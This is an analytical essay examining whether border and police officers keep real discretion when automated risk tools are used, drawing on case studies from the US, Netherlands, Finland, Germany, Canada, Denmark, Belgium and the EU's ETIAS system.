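CBP replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that this use is governed by "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution. It declined to describe specific uses, citing national security. It did not say how freely a deputy can turn down a request, or how often the flags are right.

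Former officials disagree about how well the programme works. One who worked on it in California claimed that 85% of his stops found contraband once he had learned which patterns mattered. An official from another sector knew of no successful seizures based on plate patterns alone. After the fruitless search of Schott's car, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing. If he meant stops like this one, automation bias is a poor explanation for his behaviour, since he knew the search would probably find nothing. In that case, he more likely searched the car simply because the county expected him to.

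### What followed the investigation

Within days, Senator Edward Markey asked CBP for details of the programme, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). The surveillance has continued. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) reports that by March 2026, residents of Southern California were noticing new plate readers that appeared to belong to the Border Patrol.

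In September 2026 a further case showed that the tips could also draw on financial records. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits*, identified Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington state and Texas. In May, a Montana trooper stopped a driver named Kyle Olson and told him that his number plate was partly obstructed, adding, "Just so you know, that's our reason for stopping you." Olson later received a government document in which a Border Patrol analyst wrote that he had seen financial activity suggesting drug dealing and had passed on information.

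Olson was carrying cannabis products, which he said came from the licensed farm where he worked, and prosecutors charged him with possession with intent to distribute. The tip had led police to drugs, and it isn't clear that an algorithm produced it. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) describes the agency as running bank records through a computer in bulk, but it quotes the analyst describing a person reviewing databases. CBP called the work "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* points out that CBP has refused to explain how it obtained the financial data.

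Schott won his case on 28 September 2026, when a federal jury found Bexar County liable, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026). Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, reports that the verdict centred on evidence that Schott had not crossed the painted line and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. American courts generally accept a stop for a real traffic offence even if the officer had another motive, so if Schott had let a wheel touch the line, the same tip might have led to a stop that the courts would accept. The Border Patrol had requested the stop, but the jury held the county liable, as its deputy had made it.

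### Influence and control

Defenders of the tools can reply that an officer can be influenced by a tool and still control the decision. Officers have always acted on information they did not gather themselves, such as a colleague's tip or a sniffer dog's reaction. If being influenced meant that an officer had not made the decision, Froude's argument would apply to these cases too, and no officer would ever have decided anything.

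Officers also often ignore the tools. Many of the Polish guards whom Klajn studied had official risk profiles but relied on intuition. The former agent who claimed an 85% success rate attributed it to learning which patterns mattered, which sounds more like using judgement than obeying a system.

One driver's account suggests that a system's flag can lead to a stop, but that an officer can still change his mind when he sees better evidence. Grace Knowles told the American Civil Liberties Union that an officer stopped her on a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane, and then told her that her travel patterns looked suspicious (Stanley 2026, *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*). He thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because his system showed no sightings of her car there, but he relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from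 a whiskey museum in the city. This is her recollection of one encounter, and the officer said he was with the FBI, so the system may not have been the Border Patrol's.

The reply works well for flags that an officer can see and question. It works less well for a deputy who knows only that somebody wants a car stopped, and not at all for the people a tool misses.

Officers may often agree with a tool because they defer to it or because they would have made the same decisions anyway, so the agreement rate alone wouldn't settle the dispute. Suppose a tool flags 100 drivers and officers refer 90 of them. If they would have referred 80 of those 90 without seeing the flags, the tool changed ten decisions, but if they would have referred 15, it changed 75. An agency could find out by hiding a random share of flags from officers and comparing the referral rates when flags are hidden and shown.

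Even a large effect might be good if the flags are accurate, so the agency would also need to know what officers do when a flag is wrong. It could send its own staff through the lanes with deliberately false flags. If officers refer 90% of drivers whether the flag is correct or not, their review isn't separating correct flags from wrong ones. If they refer 90% of the correctly flagged drivers but only 30% of the wrongly flagged ones, they are catching most of the mistakes. The agency would still need random searches to learn what the tool misses, which between border crossings would mean sending patrols to places without alerts.

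For the number-plate programme, the Border Patrol could start by counting how many flags its analysts drop, how many requests local police decline and how many searches find something. If analysts drop most flags and deputies often decline requests, the critics are wrong about this programme. But some of the evidence may already be gone. Babb deleted his group chat with federal agents, although Schott's lawyers recovered part of it, and a member of a similar chat had set its messages to disappear.

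## The view that frontline officers keep their discretion

Researchers who have watched border officers at work, or interviewed them at length, have mostly found that officers still decide a good deal when a computer is involved, though what they decide varies. Dutch officers could ignore a flag and often did. Officers at one Canadian crossing had to follow the computer's instructions and could choose only how to explain this to the driver.

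### Dutch officers and the Amigo-boras cameras

The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, a police force with military status, looks for irregular migrants on motorways near the Belgian and German borders. In the 2010s its officers could run a checkpoint for at most six hours a day on any one road, and they could not stop every vehicle. To help them choose which vehicles to stop, the force installed a camera system called Amigo-boras on 15 motorways and put mobile versions in several SUVs. According to official documents, the system would make selection faster and "more objective".

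Dekkers, van der Woude and Koulish (2018), in *Objectivity and Accountability in Migration Control using Risk Assessment Tools*, describe how an alert reached officers on the road. A camera photographed the front of each vehicle, without showing the people inside, and software compared the picture with risk profiles. If they matched, the software alerted the "director", an officer at a computer who checked whether the vehicle fitted the profile. The director then passed the details to a colleague near the border, who could stop the vehicle or let it go.

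A profile could combine the country of the vehicle with its type and with the age, gender and number of its occupants. The cameras could detect only the country, from the number plate, so officers had to look for everything else themselves. The profile "Human trafficking in combination with Bulgarians" appears in about three-quarters of the force's 3,282 records of profile use, but the software could do little more with it than pick out Bulgarian plates. There were similar profiles for Romanians and Hungarians.

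Between October 2013 and March 2015, researchers joined officers on 57 tours at seven locations, for about 800 hours, and filled in a form for each stop they observed. They also held 13 focus groups with officers and 18 interviews at policy level. Only 10 of the 330 forms recorded a stop prompted by an Amigo-boras flag. The system was not running at every check, but it led to few stops even when it was running.

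Officers told the researchers they regularly waved flagged vehicles through because the cameras picked out families on holiday and elderly people. When they did stop a flagged car, they often said they would have chosen it anyway. One asked why anyone would build a system to do something "a person can do, and even better".

The forms can't show how often officers overrode the system, because they cover only the vehicles that officers stopped. A shift with two flags, both followed, would produce the same record as a shift with 40 flags, two of them followed. The researchers also left out the director, who may have discarded some matches before anyone at the roadside heard about them. Officers can also easily claim afterwards that they would have stopped a car anyway, and someone who follows a tool mainly when it matches what they already believe (selective adherence) could say so sincerely.

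The Marechaussee could not settle the matter either, because Amigo-boras logged which vehicles it had flagged but not whether officers stopped them. Officers recorded the results of checks in a separate database. The force would have had to match the two sets of records by hand, and it had not done so.

Dekkers and colleagues doubt that the system made checks more objective, partly because officers could use or ignore its flags as they liked. They also consider the profiles biased for treating everyone driving a car from certain countries as a higher risk. If officers had followed every flag, selection would have been more uniform but much worse for Bulgarian holidaymakers. Nationality also influenced officers' own choices, since the force already associated particular nationalities with particular offences and officers considered the number plate an important starting point.

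The study is weaker evidence about newer tools. A Dutch officer at the roadside could see the same plate as the camera, and the driver too, so the officer could easily feel that the system added nothing. An officer using Canada's compliance indicator can less easily claim to have already known everything the indicator was based on.

Dutch checks have also changed since the fieldwork. According to *Focus op grenscontroles*, a report by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national auditors, the older checks took place up to 20 kilometres inside the country and for limited periods, whereas the controls the government reintroduced in December 2024 take place at the border and can in theory go on indefinitely. The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee's *Results of internal border controls* reports that officers checked 143,960 people at the land borders in the first year, over at least 11,210 hours.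 That is about 13 people an hour, so officers must still be choosing whom to stop. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, says the force is investing in data-driven checks and new sensors to help it select better.

### Whether the story fits

The Dutch officers thought a plate meant little without the people in the car and how they behaved. In *‘When something doesn’t fit the story’*, Fabritius (2024) found a more developed version of this idea among Finnish border guards. She interviewed guards and observed at the Border and Coast Guard Academy to learn how guards decide whether to let a traveller pass or send them for further inspection.

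The guards said they became suspicious when a traveller's story did not "fit" or "feel right". Fabritius calls what they assess the "story-human", meaning the traveller's body, account and documents, together with the setting in which they meet. Data systems supply only pieces of this. In an invented example, a database shows that a man has a valid visa and a return ticket. He says he has come to hike in Lapland in January, but he is wearing thin shoes and can't name where he will sleep. No single detail is wrong, but a guard might still want to ask more. The man might then explain that a friend is meeting him with boots and has booked the cabin.

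Guards said that technology did not challenge this discretion. They saw it as central to their professional worth, so they have a reason to play down how much a screen influences them. Fabritius's interviews and her observation at the academy are better evidence of how guards understand the job than of what they do when a database record contradicts a traveller's account.

For *Gut Feelings and Algorithms*, Kühne and Paul (2024) made 17 observations at three German airports and a laboratory, lasting from half a day to two weeks, and recorded 37 in-depth interviews. In one scene, a border guard puts a passport in a scanner, and the software flags parts of it as doubtful. The screen also fills with red hits for lost, stolen or confiscated documents and phones. She quickly checks whether any of them concerns this passport. Then she reads the stamps and asks where the traveller has come from,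 why, for how long, and what they do for a living.

The databases are sometimes configured so loosely that most travellers set off an alert. Guards therefore spend much of their time clearing false alerts before, or while, they form suspicions of their own. Kühne and Paul saw guards overrule the computer, but also describe how much attention guards had to give it during conversations with travellers.

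Another example comes from airport security staff, who are not border officers but face a similar problem. A screener named Dana saw a small square object in an X-ray image and was inclined to raise the highest alarm. "Nothing is missing," she said, meaning the object had everything a dangerous one would need. Her manager felt that something was missing but couldn't say what. He asked the passenger, who said it was an e-cigarette, and he accepted the answer. Two experienced people had opposite gut feelings about the same image, and asking the passenger did more to resolve the question than relying on either feeling.

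Kühne and Paul compare this kind of judgement with attempts to automate the search for harmful intent. Guards use "baselining": they learn what is normal at a given place and time and notice departures from it. Laboratory researchers use "ground truthing", in which they gather examples labelled as true or false and train software to separate them. One researcher described starting with perhaps 2,000 people who had lied, along with data on their facial expressions, blood flow and the timing of their answers. He assumed that some features would distinguish liars from others, and the algorithm was meant to find them.

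A guard can adjust when a delayed flight leaves everyone in the queue tired and irritable. The software relies only on past examples that people have labelled. A researcher who works on recognising body postures admitted that labelling is often a compromise between accuracy, time and money. The automated version therefore still depends on human judgement, but neither the guard nor the traveller can question the judgements made during labelling.

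The two methods also share a weakness, because both partly assume that bad intentions show in the body. Guards mentioned travellers who avoided their gaze or answered too slowly, but Kühne and Paul quote other researchers, who state in a review that there are "no nonverbal behaviours that are indicative of deception". If that is right, asking where someone is staying and checking the answer has a better basis than watching their eyes. Officers who say that software can't replace their intuition may be right but still overrate what they can learn from it.

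### Blaming the computer

Officers at the Cornwall crossing in Ontario had much less freedom to disregard the computer. *Don’t Blame Me, It’s Just the Computer Telling Me To Do This* (Kalman, 2015) draws on more than a year of fieldwork there and in Akwesasne, the Mohawk territory whose residents make up most of the traffic. Kalman interviewed current and retired officers, crossed the border more than 500 times, and attended a human rights tribunal hearing on a young Mohawk woman's discrimination complaint.

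The computer could direct an officer to send someone to secondary inspection either at random or because the person had a flag. A flag might refer to an unpaid fine, an arrest or just another officer's hunch. Its meaning wasn't always clear, and Kalman once saw officers spend about a dozen minutes trying to work out a flag code.

Officers had to carry out these referrals. The system logged the instruction and whether the traveller had gone to secondary inspection, and cameras recorded the lane. A retired officer complained that a random referral could force him to send in an 80-year-old woman during a February snowstorm, even though he had already seen her four times that day on her way to and from her children. Another had to refer people he knew. He had taken pride in being "the chill guy", and he told Kalman that he retired early because he couldn't handle the stress.

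Canadian officers had gained powers since the 1990s, including the power to make arrests and carry guns. But the Cornwall officers thought of discretion mainly as the freedom not to use their powers, and the computer had taken that freedom away.

The Canadian agency required officers to comply with referrals and could check whether they did, whereas the Dutch Marechaussee let its officers ignore flags and kept no usable record of when they did so. The sophistication of the software had little to do with this contrast, since even a random referral, which involves no assessment of the traveller, bound Canadian officers more tightly than a risk profile bound Dutch ones. Recording need not restrict officers in this way, because an agency could log every override and ask for a reason without treating it as misconduct.

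Kalman argues that officers found a different kind of discretion in deciding how to present a referral. They could tell the driver that the computer had ordered it. He calls this "face work", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the ways people protect their own image and each other's in a conversation. The officer comes across as someone who wouldn't have chosen to search this driver, and the driver can still feel law-abiding. A retired officer told the tribunal that he sometimes did this, partly to calm a situation and partly because he did not believe in random referrals. The agency's lawyer seemed surprised that he would tell travellers this at all.

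Kalman experienced the effect himself when an American officer apologised to him and his father because the computer had marked them for a random stop. They felt sorrier for the officer than for themselves and were more willing to cooperate.

It's debatable whether choosing how to explain a stop counts as discretion, since the driver still has to park and wait, and everyone chooses how to phrase bad news. But the choice matters more when the explanation is untrue. Kalman notes that nothing directly prevents an officer from attributing their own hunch to the computer, and suggests that the agency could ban the practice. Even a truthful explanation can mislead, because the flag may have begun as another officer's feeling, and a driver who blames the computer won't think to ask what that officer wrote.

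Cornwall is an unusual crossing because officers meet the same people several times a day, and many of those people reject the border's legitimacy, so staying on good terms matters more than elsewhere. Kalman also relied heavily on retired officers who disliked the changes. He cites earlier research by Karine Côté-Boucher suggesting that younger officers tended to take computers for granted. He did his fieldwork in 2012 and 2013, well before the agency began testing its compliance indicator.

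### Guards at the Copenhagen gates

At Copenhagen Airport, guards can overrule an automated decision as it happens, but they have little say in how strict the automation is. For *Border control and blurred responsibilities at the airport*, Møhl (2019) spent five months with the border police there in 2016 and 2017. She sat with guards who watched the electronic gates that holders of European biometric passports can use to enter and leave the Schengen area.

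A traveller scans their passport, walks into a glass enclosure and looks at a camera. Software compares the live image with the passport photo and scores the match from 0 to 100. The exit opens if the score reaches a set threshold and the passport produces no hit in the police databases. A guard named Sandra watched six gates at once from a booth. She opened the exit by hand when she could see that the software had mistaken someone's luggage for a second person, or had failed to match a face that she could easily match herself. Most database hits were false. When a hit appeared, she read the details and called a police officer if she was unsure.

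Guards disagreed that the gates did their job for them. One told Møhl that a machine "can't think" and that managers who wanted a faster flow could lower its vigilance with a click of the mouse, but could not lower his.

Managers and others argued over the threshold. The airport company wanted queues to move, partly because people can't shop while they wait at passport control, and it tracked the crowd with sensors in the ceiling. The police wanted to follow Frontex's stricter recommendation. In Møhl's illustration of the dispute, the recommended score is 50, the company prefers 42 and the setting ends up somewhere in between. A technician from the maintenance firm changed the setting, and guards could see on their screens that people were getting through with lower scores. Those involved found it hard to say who had made the decision.

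The guard was right that nobody could lower his vigilance, but the threshold affects which faces he has a reason to examine. Imagine that 1,000 honest travellers and 10 people with borrowed passports use the gates. With the threshold at 50, 60 of the honest travellers and 9 of the impostors score below it. With the threshold at 42, only 20 and 7 do. The lower setting spares the guard 40 needless checks and leaves his judgement in the remaining cases as good as before, but two more impostors get through unless he happens to notice them as they walk past.

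In one real case, an airline's security agent noticed a man trying to board a flight to London with someone else's passport. Police then ran him through the gate three times, and he almost passed once. Sandra concluded that sometimes the machine works better and sometimes the human eye does. Møhl's study covers only one airport and doesn't measure which of the two works better more often.

### Correcting errors and letting prejudice through

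Discretion corrected some mistakes in these studies. Sandra let through people whom the software had failed to recognise, German guards cleared false database hits, and Dutch officers spared some families a pointless stop. Officers could see most of these errors at once or resolve them with a question. They would find it much harder to notice that a plausible risk score was wrong.

The same freedom let officers act on crude ideas about who looks suspicious. Møhl followed an officer named Hans and a new colleague to meet a flight from an Italian city. Flights within the Schengen area are normally exempt from border control, but police could make random checks. The authorities classed certain routes as "high-risk" because undocumented migrants might use them. "We don't stop Mr. and Mrs. Hansen," Hans explained. He claimed he could spot undocumented Afghan men by their clothes, especially their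 shoes.

Nearly all the passengers were Danish tourists coming home. Four were of African origin, and the officers stopped three of them, all of whom had the right documents. The fourth got past because the officers were busy.

Officers, not software, picked those passengers. The authorities had labelled a route, and the officers turned that label into a judgement about skin colour. Several officers told Møhl that this amounted to racial profiling, and one said that if she hadn't been a racist before, the work was making her one. The officers could choose whom to check, but their unit had to carry out a certain number of checks each week. Hans wrote down the flight number and how many people he had checked, so his record wouldn't show why he had picked them.

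The Dutch Marechaussee has run similar checks since July 2025 on flights within Schengen that it associates with irregular migration and cross-border crime, according to a letter from the Minister van Asiel en Migratie (2026). Dutch policy has excluded ethnicity from both risk profiles and officers' individual choices since November 2021. An appeal court in The Hague ruled on ethnic profiling by the Marechaussee in February 2023, and Bamenga (2024) raised the ruling with ministers planning tougher border checks in *Vragen van het lid Bamenga (D66) aan de Ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken*. An auditor can read a risk profile to see whether it mentions ethnicity, but can't check an officer's reasoning in the same way.

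Prejudice can also last longer in people's heads than in a database. A retired Cornwall officer told Kalman that older colleagues had warned him about a man they had caught 12 years earlier. He watched the man for more than 30 years and passed the warning on to new officers when the man was about 90. Kalman points out that someone could have deleted a flag on a computer. Someone would still have had to decide to delete it, but they would have known where to find it.

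Dekkers and colleagues report figures from an agency that did record overrides. American immigration authorities used a tool to recommend whether to detain or release people already in custody, a slower decision than a roadside stop. Among 585 cases from the Baltimore area in 2013, the tool made a recommendation in 461 and referred the other 124 to a supervisor. Staff overrode the recommendation in 101 of those 461 cases (21.9%).

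Dekkers and colleagues then add the 21.2% of all cases that the tool left open, and conclude that 43.1% of decisions did not rest on a recommendation. But the two percentages they add are shares of different totals. The correct figure is 225 out of 585, or 38.5%, which is still a lot.

In 55 of the 101 overrides, staff were more lenient than the tool, for example by releasing someone it had recommended detaining. In the other 46 they were stricter, mostly by refusing the chance of bond, which is release in return for a financial guarantee. The tool recommended release only five times, each time under community supervision, and staff detained four of those people. Staff therefore used their discretion in both directions, but the figures can't show whether they were right, because they don't include what people did after release.

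A border agency could at least compare what searches find. If officers found violations in 6% of the vehicles they chose themselves and 2% of those the system flagged, that would support the Dutch officers' confidence in themselves. But if they found violations in 9% of the German cars they chose and 3% of the Romanian ones, they would probably be stopping Romanians on weaker grounds. The Marechaussee couldn't easily make either comparison because its two databases weren't connected. It also couldn't easily tell whether an officer who blamed Amigo-boras for a bad stop was telling the truth.

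## The view that judgement moves to targeting centres and system designers

Dutch officers could ignore a flag from the Amigo-boras cameras, but other staff had written the profiles that made a Bulgarian number plate a reason for one. Some researchers think choices like this now matter more than much of what happens at the roadside or the booth. In their view, officials still exercise plenty of discretion, but a growing share of it belongs to people the traveller never meets, who write the scenarios, set the thresholds, and review the matches to decide which ones to pass on to an officer.

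Air travel suits this argument well, because airlines send data about their passengers before they land. Changes at airports have also pushed work towards targeting centres. According to NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, self-service kiosks gave Canadian officers fewer chances to observe travellers and talk to them, so the agency came to rely more on assessing people before arrival. (NSIRA, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, is the country's oversight body for security work.)

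### What staff look at in a targeting centre

For *Decisions at the data border*, Hall (2017) interviewed 25 people who process passenger data at a European targeting centre. Police, immigration and customs staff share an open-plan office there and work around the clock. Hall agreed not to identify the centre. Its security rules prevented her from watching the staff at work, so she relied on what they told her.

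Some of their work starts when software finds a possible match between a passenger and a watchlist. A junior processor checks other records to decide whether the passenger is the person on the list. If so, a senior colleague reviews the match and alerts the port, where officers decide what to do.

Other matches come from targeting scenarios that staff run against booking data, which can include payment details, travel companions and the full itinerary. One processor gave the example of telling the system to pick out passengers on a particular flight who had collected their tickets three days before departure.

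Many of the watchlist matches were poor. The software gave them scores from 91 to 100, but a processor said that 91 meant no match and that even 100 was sometimes wrong. Birth years of 2001 and 2011 could count as a possible match because they differ by one digit. One staff member called clearing such errors "monotonous, very, very boring".

In one case, a passenger flying to northern Iraq shared a name, Mohammed Ali, and a birth date, 1 January 1990, with an Afghan on a watchlist. The processor dismissed the match. The processor had good reason to doubt it, because the name is extremely common and officials often enter 1 January for people who don't know their exact birthday. But the processor also reasoned that an Afghan wouldn't want to go to northern Iraq. This is a guess about a whole nationality, much like the Copenhagen officer's belief that he could recognise Afghans by their shoes,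 and nobody at the airport could have questioned it.

Staff also tried to work out the reasons behind a booking. Someone who often takes budget flights to the Mediterranean might smuggle cigarettes, play golf or live there. A family that lands at midnight might be hiding something, or might have bought the cheapest tickets. The Finnish guards whom Fabritius interviewed made similar judgements, but they could ask the traveller to explain, whereas a processor can only look for more data.

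The data can reveal things an officer at a booth would struggle to see. One interviewee described travellers who arrive with several old passports stapled together, full of stamps from countries that record only entries or only exits. On the screen, the same history might show at once that someone with a visitor's visa spends most of the year in the country.

The staff were reluctant to describe this work as making decisions. Some had been frontline officers and felt they had lost discretion by moving to the centre. A senior processor thought junior colleagues "shouldn't actually be taking decisions at all". Another described passing a decision to the port so that someone there could make a further decision. Hall argues that they were still exercising discretion, because every match required a judgement about a particular person.

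She seems right, especially about dismissals. An officer at the port can correct a mistaken alert by talking to the passenger. But senior staff reviewed matches that juniors had confirmed, so a match that a junior wrongly dismissed might never be checked again.

The centre's rules may have made such mistakes more likely. Staff regarded claiming a match and then mishandling it as the most serious error, worse than missing a suspect. One said that if they didn't notice something, "I think we get away with it". Fear of blame, which gives an officer at the booth a reason to search, could give a tired processor at the centre a reason to leave a doubtful match alone. Hall's interviews can't show how often that happened.

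### From an airline's data to a Canadian airport

NSIRA had much better access to Canada's National Targeting Centre. It examined the centre's work between November 2020 and September 2021, saw a live demonstration, and obtained the supporting files for 12 scenarios and a sample of 83 "targets", the centre's instructions to airport officers to examine someone. In 2019–20, CBSA received data on 33.9 million air travellers. The programme had the equivalent of 92 full-time staff, or about one for every 370,000 passengers, so staff had to rely on software or a quick glance to rule out nearly everyone.

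The airline's data goes into CBSA's passenger system, and the centre then selects people for closer review in two ways. In the scenario method, software checks everyone on every inbound flight against a set of scenarios and selects those who match all the indicators in at least one. In the manual method, a targeting officer picks a flight that seems risky and chooses passengers from its list. The officer relies on what CBSA calls a personal "mental model" of a high-risk traveller, built from intelligence and experience.

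Staff then review the people selected by querying government databases and searching the open internet, including social media. If the concern is national security, they must also ask other Canadian departments and US Customs and Border Protection for information. They try to "negate" the original concern, and if they can't, they issue a target.

A passenger whom staff cannot clear can therefore become a target, even if staff find nothing new against them. This presumably disadvantages people with common names or few records, because staff can find little information that would clear them.

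The targeting centre sends the airport a target with an account of the suspected risk, and officers there must refer the passenger to secondary examination. They ask increasingly detailed questions and may search luggage or, with a manager's approval, a phone.

In 2019–20, the centre issued targets for 15% of the people it reviewed. On average, a quarter of targets led to an enforcement action or useful intelligence. If both figures applied to the same 100 people, centre staff would clear 85 and airport officers would examine 15, and about four of those examinations would lead to one of these results. By this rough estimate, the centre makes most of the decisions to clear someone, and those passengers never learn that staff reviewed them.

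### Weak reasons for suspicion

NSIRA concluded that CBSA had not adequately justified the indicators in 11 of the 12 scenarios. Four scenarios relied on information more than five years old. For nine, CBSA could not find one or more of the documents it had cited. Staff had supported one scenario with an opinion article that contained speculative claims.

For 11 scenarios, the files also didn't show whether the indicators came from a real pattern or from a few cases. Suppose officers caught three smugglers in one year who had all paid cash and travelled alone. A scenario built on those features would fit all three, but it would also select many honest travellers. Any arrests that followed might seem to confirm the scenario. Four of the 12 files contained no evidence that the indicators had ever been associated with a confirmed violation.

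Poor paperwork doesn't prove that a scenario is bad, and CBSA had plenty of intelligence that it might have used to justify these ones. But many of the scenarios also had weak results, with fewer than 5% of matching passengers leading to an enforcement action or relevant intelligence. Three scenarios produced nothing in two years. The share of targets that produced a result ranged from 4.8% for one scenario to 72.7% for another, and many scenarios turned up problems other than the one they were meant to find. A low rate is easier to defend for a rare and very dangerous offence than for an ordinary one.

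CBSA also couldn't show that its targets did better than chance, because it didn't track the results of random referrals for comparison. The agency's later figures comparing random searches with selected ones don't show this either, because they combine many kinds of searches of travellers' goods and don't separate out the targeting centre's choices.

Some indicators were characteristics protected by Canadian human rights law, such as age, sex and national or ethnic origin, or were closely related to them. CBSA added indicators of behaviour to keep scenarios from depending mainly on these, but some, such as travelling on a passport, were so broad that they made little difference.

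Each national security scenario used its own mix of indicators, but together they concentrated on one type of passenger, a pattern that was hard to see in any single scenario. The public version of NSIRA's review leaves out the description of that type. CBSA regularly reviewed its scenarios one at a time, but NSIRA found no clear sign that it also reviewed their overall effect. An airport officer, who meets one targeted passenger at a time, would be even less likely to notice the pattern.

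This complicates CBSA's own comparison, which favoured the centre over airport officers. The comparison grouped passengers by the average income of their country of citizenship, so a set of scenarios could look balanced and still select far too many young men, or too many people from one country.

People selected for review can lose time and privacy, and may feel that the law doesn't protect them equally, especially if they are selected on every trip. NSIRA found a risk of discrimination but did not conclude that CBSA had discriminated unlawfully. It noted that the agency didn't collect the demographic data needed to find out. Targeting officers had received no specific human rights training.

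NSIRA could read the scenarios, but it couldn't establish why targeting officers had picked particular passengers by the manual method, because the officers didn't consistently record their reasons. Moving judgement from a booth to an office therefore makes it easier to check only if people in the office record the reasons for their decisions.

### Belgian customs officers

Belgian customs shows a fuller transfer of judgement, although this case concerns goods, not travellers. For *Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police*, Lenjou (2025) spent three months visiting central and regional departments, where she met more than 70 officers, and interviewed 39 people inside and outside the customs service.

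Officers told her they used to choose which goods to inspect, plan the inspection and carry it out. Belgium introduced electronic declarations in 2007, and the service has since divided these tasks. A department in Brussels analyses risks and turns them into profiles. When a declaration matches a profile, a regional team refines the proposed inspection and a control room schedules it. A frontline officer then goes to find the goods.

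One officer said, "We have lost our touch." A regional director said that officers could no longer inspect goods they sensed were wrong unless someone had scheduled the inspection. Control-room staff generally avoided looking at the risk profiles behind the inspections they scheduled.

The arrangement also made it harder for the offices to learn from each other. Frontline officers complained that nobody told them why they were inspecting a particular shipment. Staff in Brussels complained that officers' reports said too little about why goods did or didn't comply, information they needed to improve the profiles. But the control room gave officers a fixed time for each inspection, including the drive and the search for the goods, so they had little time to write more. And if officers can't follow up their own suspicions, staff in Brussels have one less way to discover what the profiles miss.

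Some officers saw a benefit in having less power. One said that a drug gang gains little by bribing an inspector who can't choose which containers to open. The same officer added that selection was now the service most vulnerable to corruption, which shows that the valuable decisions are now made there. Dividing the work may still make bribery harder, since a gang might have to corrupt several departments.

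Lenjou thinks local expertise remains. The regional teams include people who know the area, and they can adjust what Brussels proposes. Frontline officers also need a lot of technical knowledge, because they apply changing rules to everything from live donkeys to paintings. They have lost much of their say over what to inspect, but they still judge whether the goods comply, which has become harder.

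### ETIAS and decisions before departure

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) would move part of the decision about a traveller to before they leave home. Citizens of 59 visa-exempt countries would have to apply online before a short visit to any of 30 European countries, according to the Government of the Netherlands.

According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, software would compare each application with European databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. A central unit at Frontex would define the indicators and process the applications. Under the 2018 regulation that created the system, the unit's staff would first check whether a match really concerned the applicant. If it did, or if they were unsure, a member state's national unit would review the case by hand and approve or refuse the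 application.

The Commission expects to process most applications within minutes, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, but a request for more information could take up to 14 days and an interview up to 30. Most applicants would therefore get an answer without anyone reading their form, and the choice of indicators would help determine which forms a person reads.

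Statewatch reports that an advisory board on fundamental rights has warned Frontex about indicators that stand in for race, such as nationality and city of residence. A rule that singled out people from Detroit, where about 80% of residents are Black, could disadvantage Black applicants even if the form never asked about race. It is also unsettled how far artificial intelligence might take over the review of risky applications.

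Frontex also influences national authorities more broadly by providing the common model their analysts use to assess border risks, as Halilovic explains in *The politics of risk analysis in EU border management*. The data it collects cover matters such as illegal crossings, refusals of entry and forged documents, but include little about legal migration. Governments must take its analyses into account, but they make the final decisions about individuals, and political considerations have sometimes overridden the analysis.

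Under ETIAS, border guards would still have to check travellers, because an authorisation allows entry only if the traveller meets the other entry conditions. Guards could turn away someone the system had wrongly approved, but they would have no chance to correct most wrongful refusals, because most people wrongly refused would never reach the border.

An American case gives some idea of such a refusal. In February 2020, Eyal Weizman, director of the research group Forensic Architecture, learned that the United States had revoked his permission to travel without a visa. Van Den Meerssche (2021), in *Virtual Borders*, recounts that an officer at the US embassy in London told him an algorithm had identified him as a security threat. The officer asked him to help work out why by describing his past travel and contacts, and he declined.

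Van Den Meerssche argues that risk scoring can create groups that nobody recognises as groups, such as people linked only by a pattern of trips and contacts. These people may be treated alike without ever learning that they share a grievance. The argument is plausible, but he bases it largely on European pilot projects rather than systems in everyday use. The Canadian scenarios relied on much more familiar categories, and Van Den Meerssche accepts that older inequalities can persist in the new tools.

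ETIAS is not operating in December 2026. A year earlier, eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the bloc's border databases, was preparing to launch it by the end of 2026. *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported in August that the Commission had postponed the launch without setting a new date. The launch still had no date in mid-October, according to *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026). Since the EU has promised several months' notice, the system almost certainly won't start before 2027.

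### What the officer can still do

Border agencies can reply that the officer still meets the traveller and can question, refuse or release them. Canadian results support this. If about three-quarters of targets lead to nothing, airport officers evidently don't treat a target as proof of guilt. They can also refer passengers whom the targeting centre didn't select.

But by the time an airport officer releases a traveller, staff may have read their social media posts, and the traveller has been through an examination that the officer had no power to waive. The same scenario could select them again on the next trip, and only the people who maintain the scenario could prevent that.

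The word "moves" can also be misleading. Belgian officers did largely lose the power to act on their own suspicions. But in Canada, much of the centre's work is additional, because no officer at a booth ever had time to study the booking records of 33.9 million people. Canadian airport officers have lost some control over whom they examine, but they can still act on their own suspicions.

How officers can act on a target also depends on the information it contains. If it describes a suspected offence and the reasons for suspicion, they can ask about those reasons and let the traveller go when the answers make sense. Most of the manually selected targets that NSIRA examined contained specific information about the passenger. But its reviewers could clearly identify a suspected terrorism offence or serious transnational crime, the purposes for which CBSA's policy allows it to use booking data,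 in only 29 of 59. An officer who receives a vaguer target has no particular suspicion to rule out, and so may search for longer.

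## Do officers follow risk scores, and do they catch the errors?

In an invented example, 100 of every 10,000 travellers at a crossing carry contraband. A tool flags 80 of them and misses the other 20. It also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 travellers who carry nothing. Officers who search everyone it flags will find contraband in 80 of 575 searches, or about 14%.

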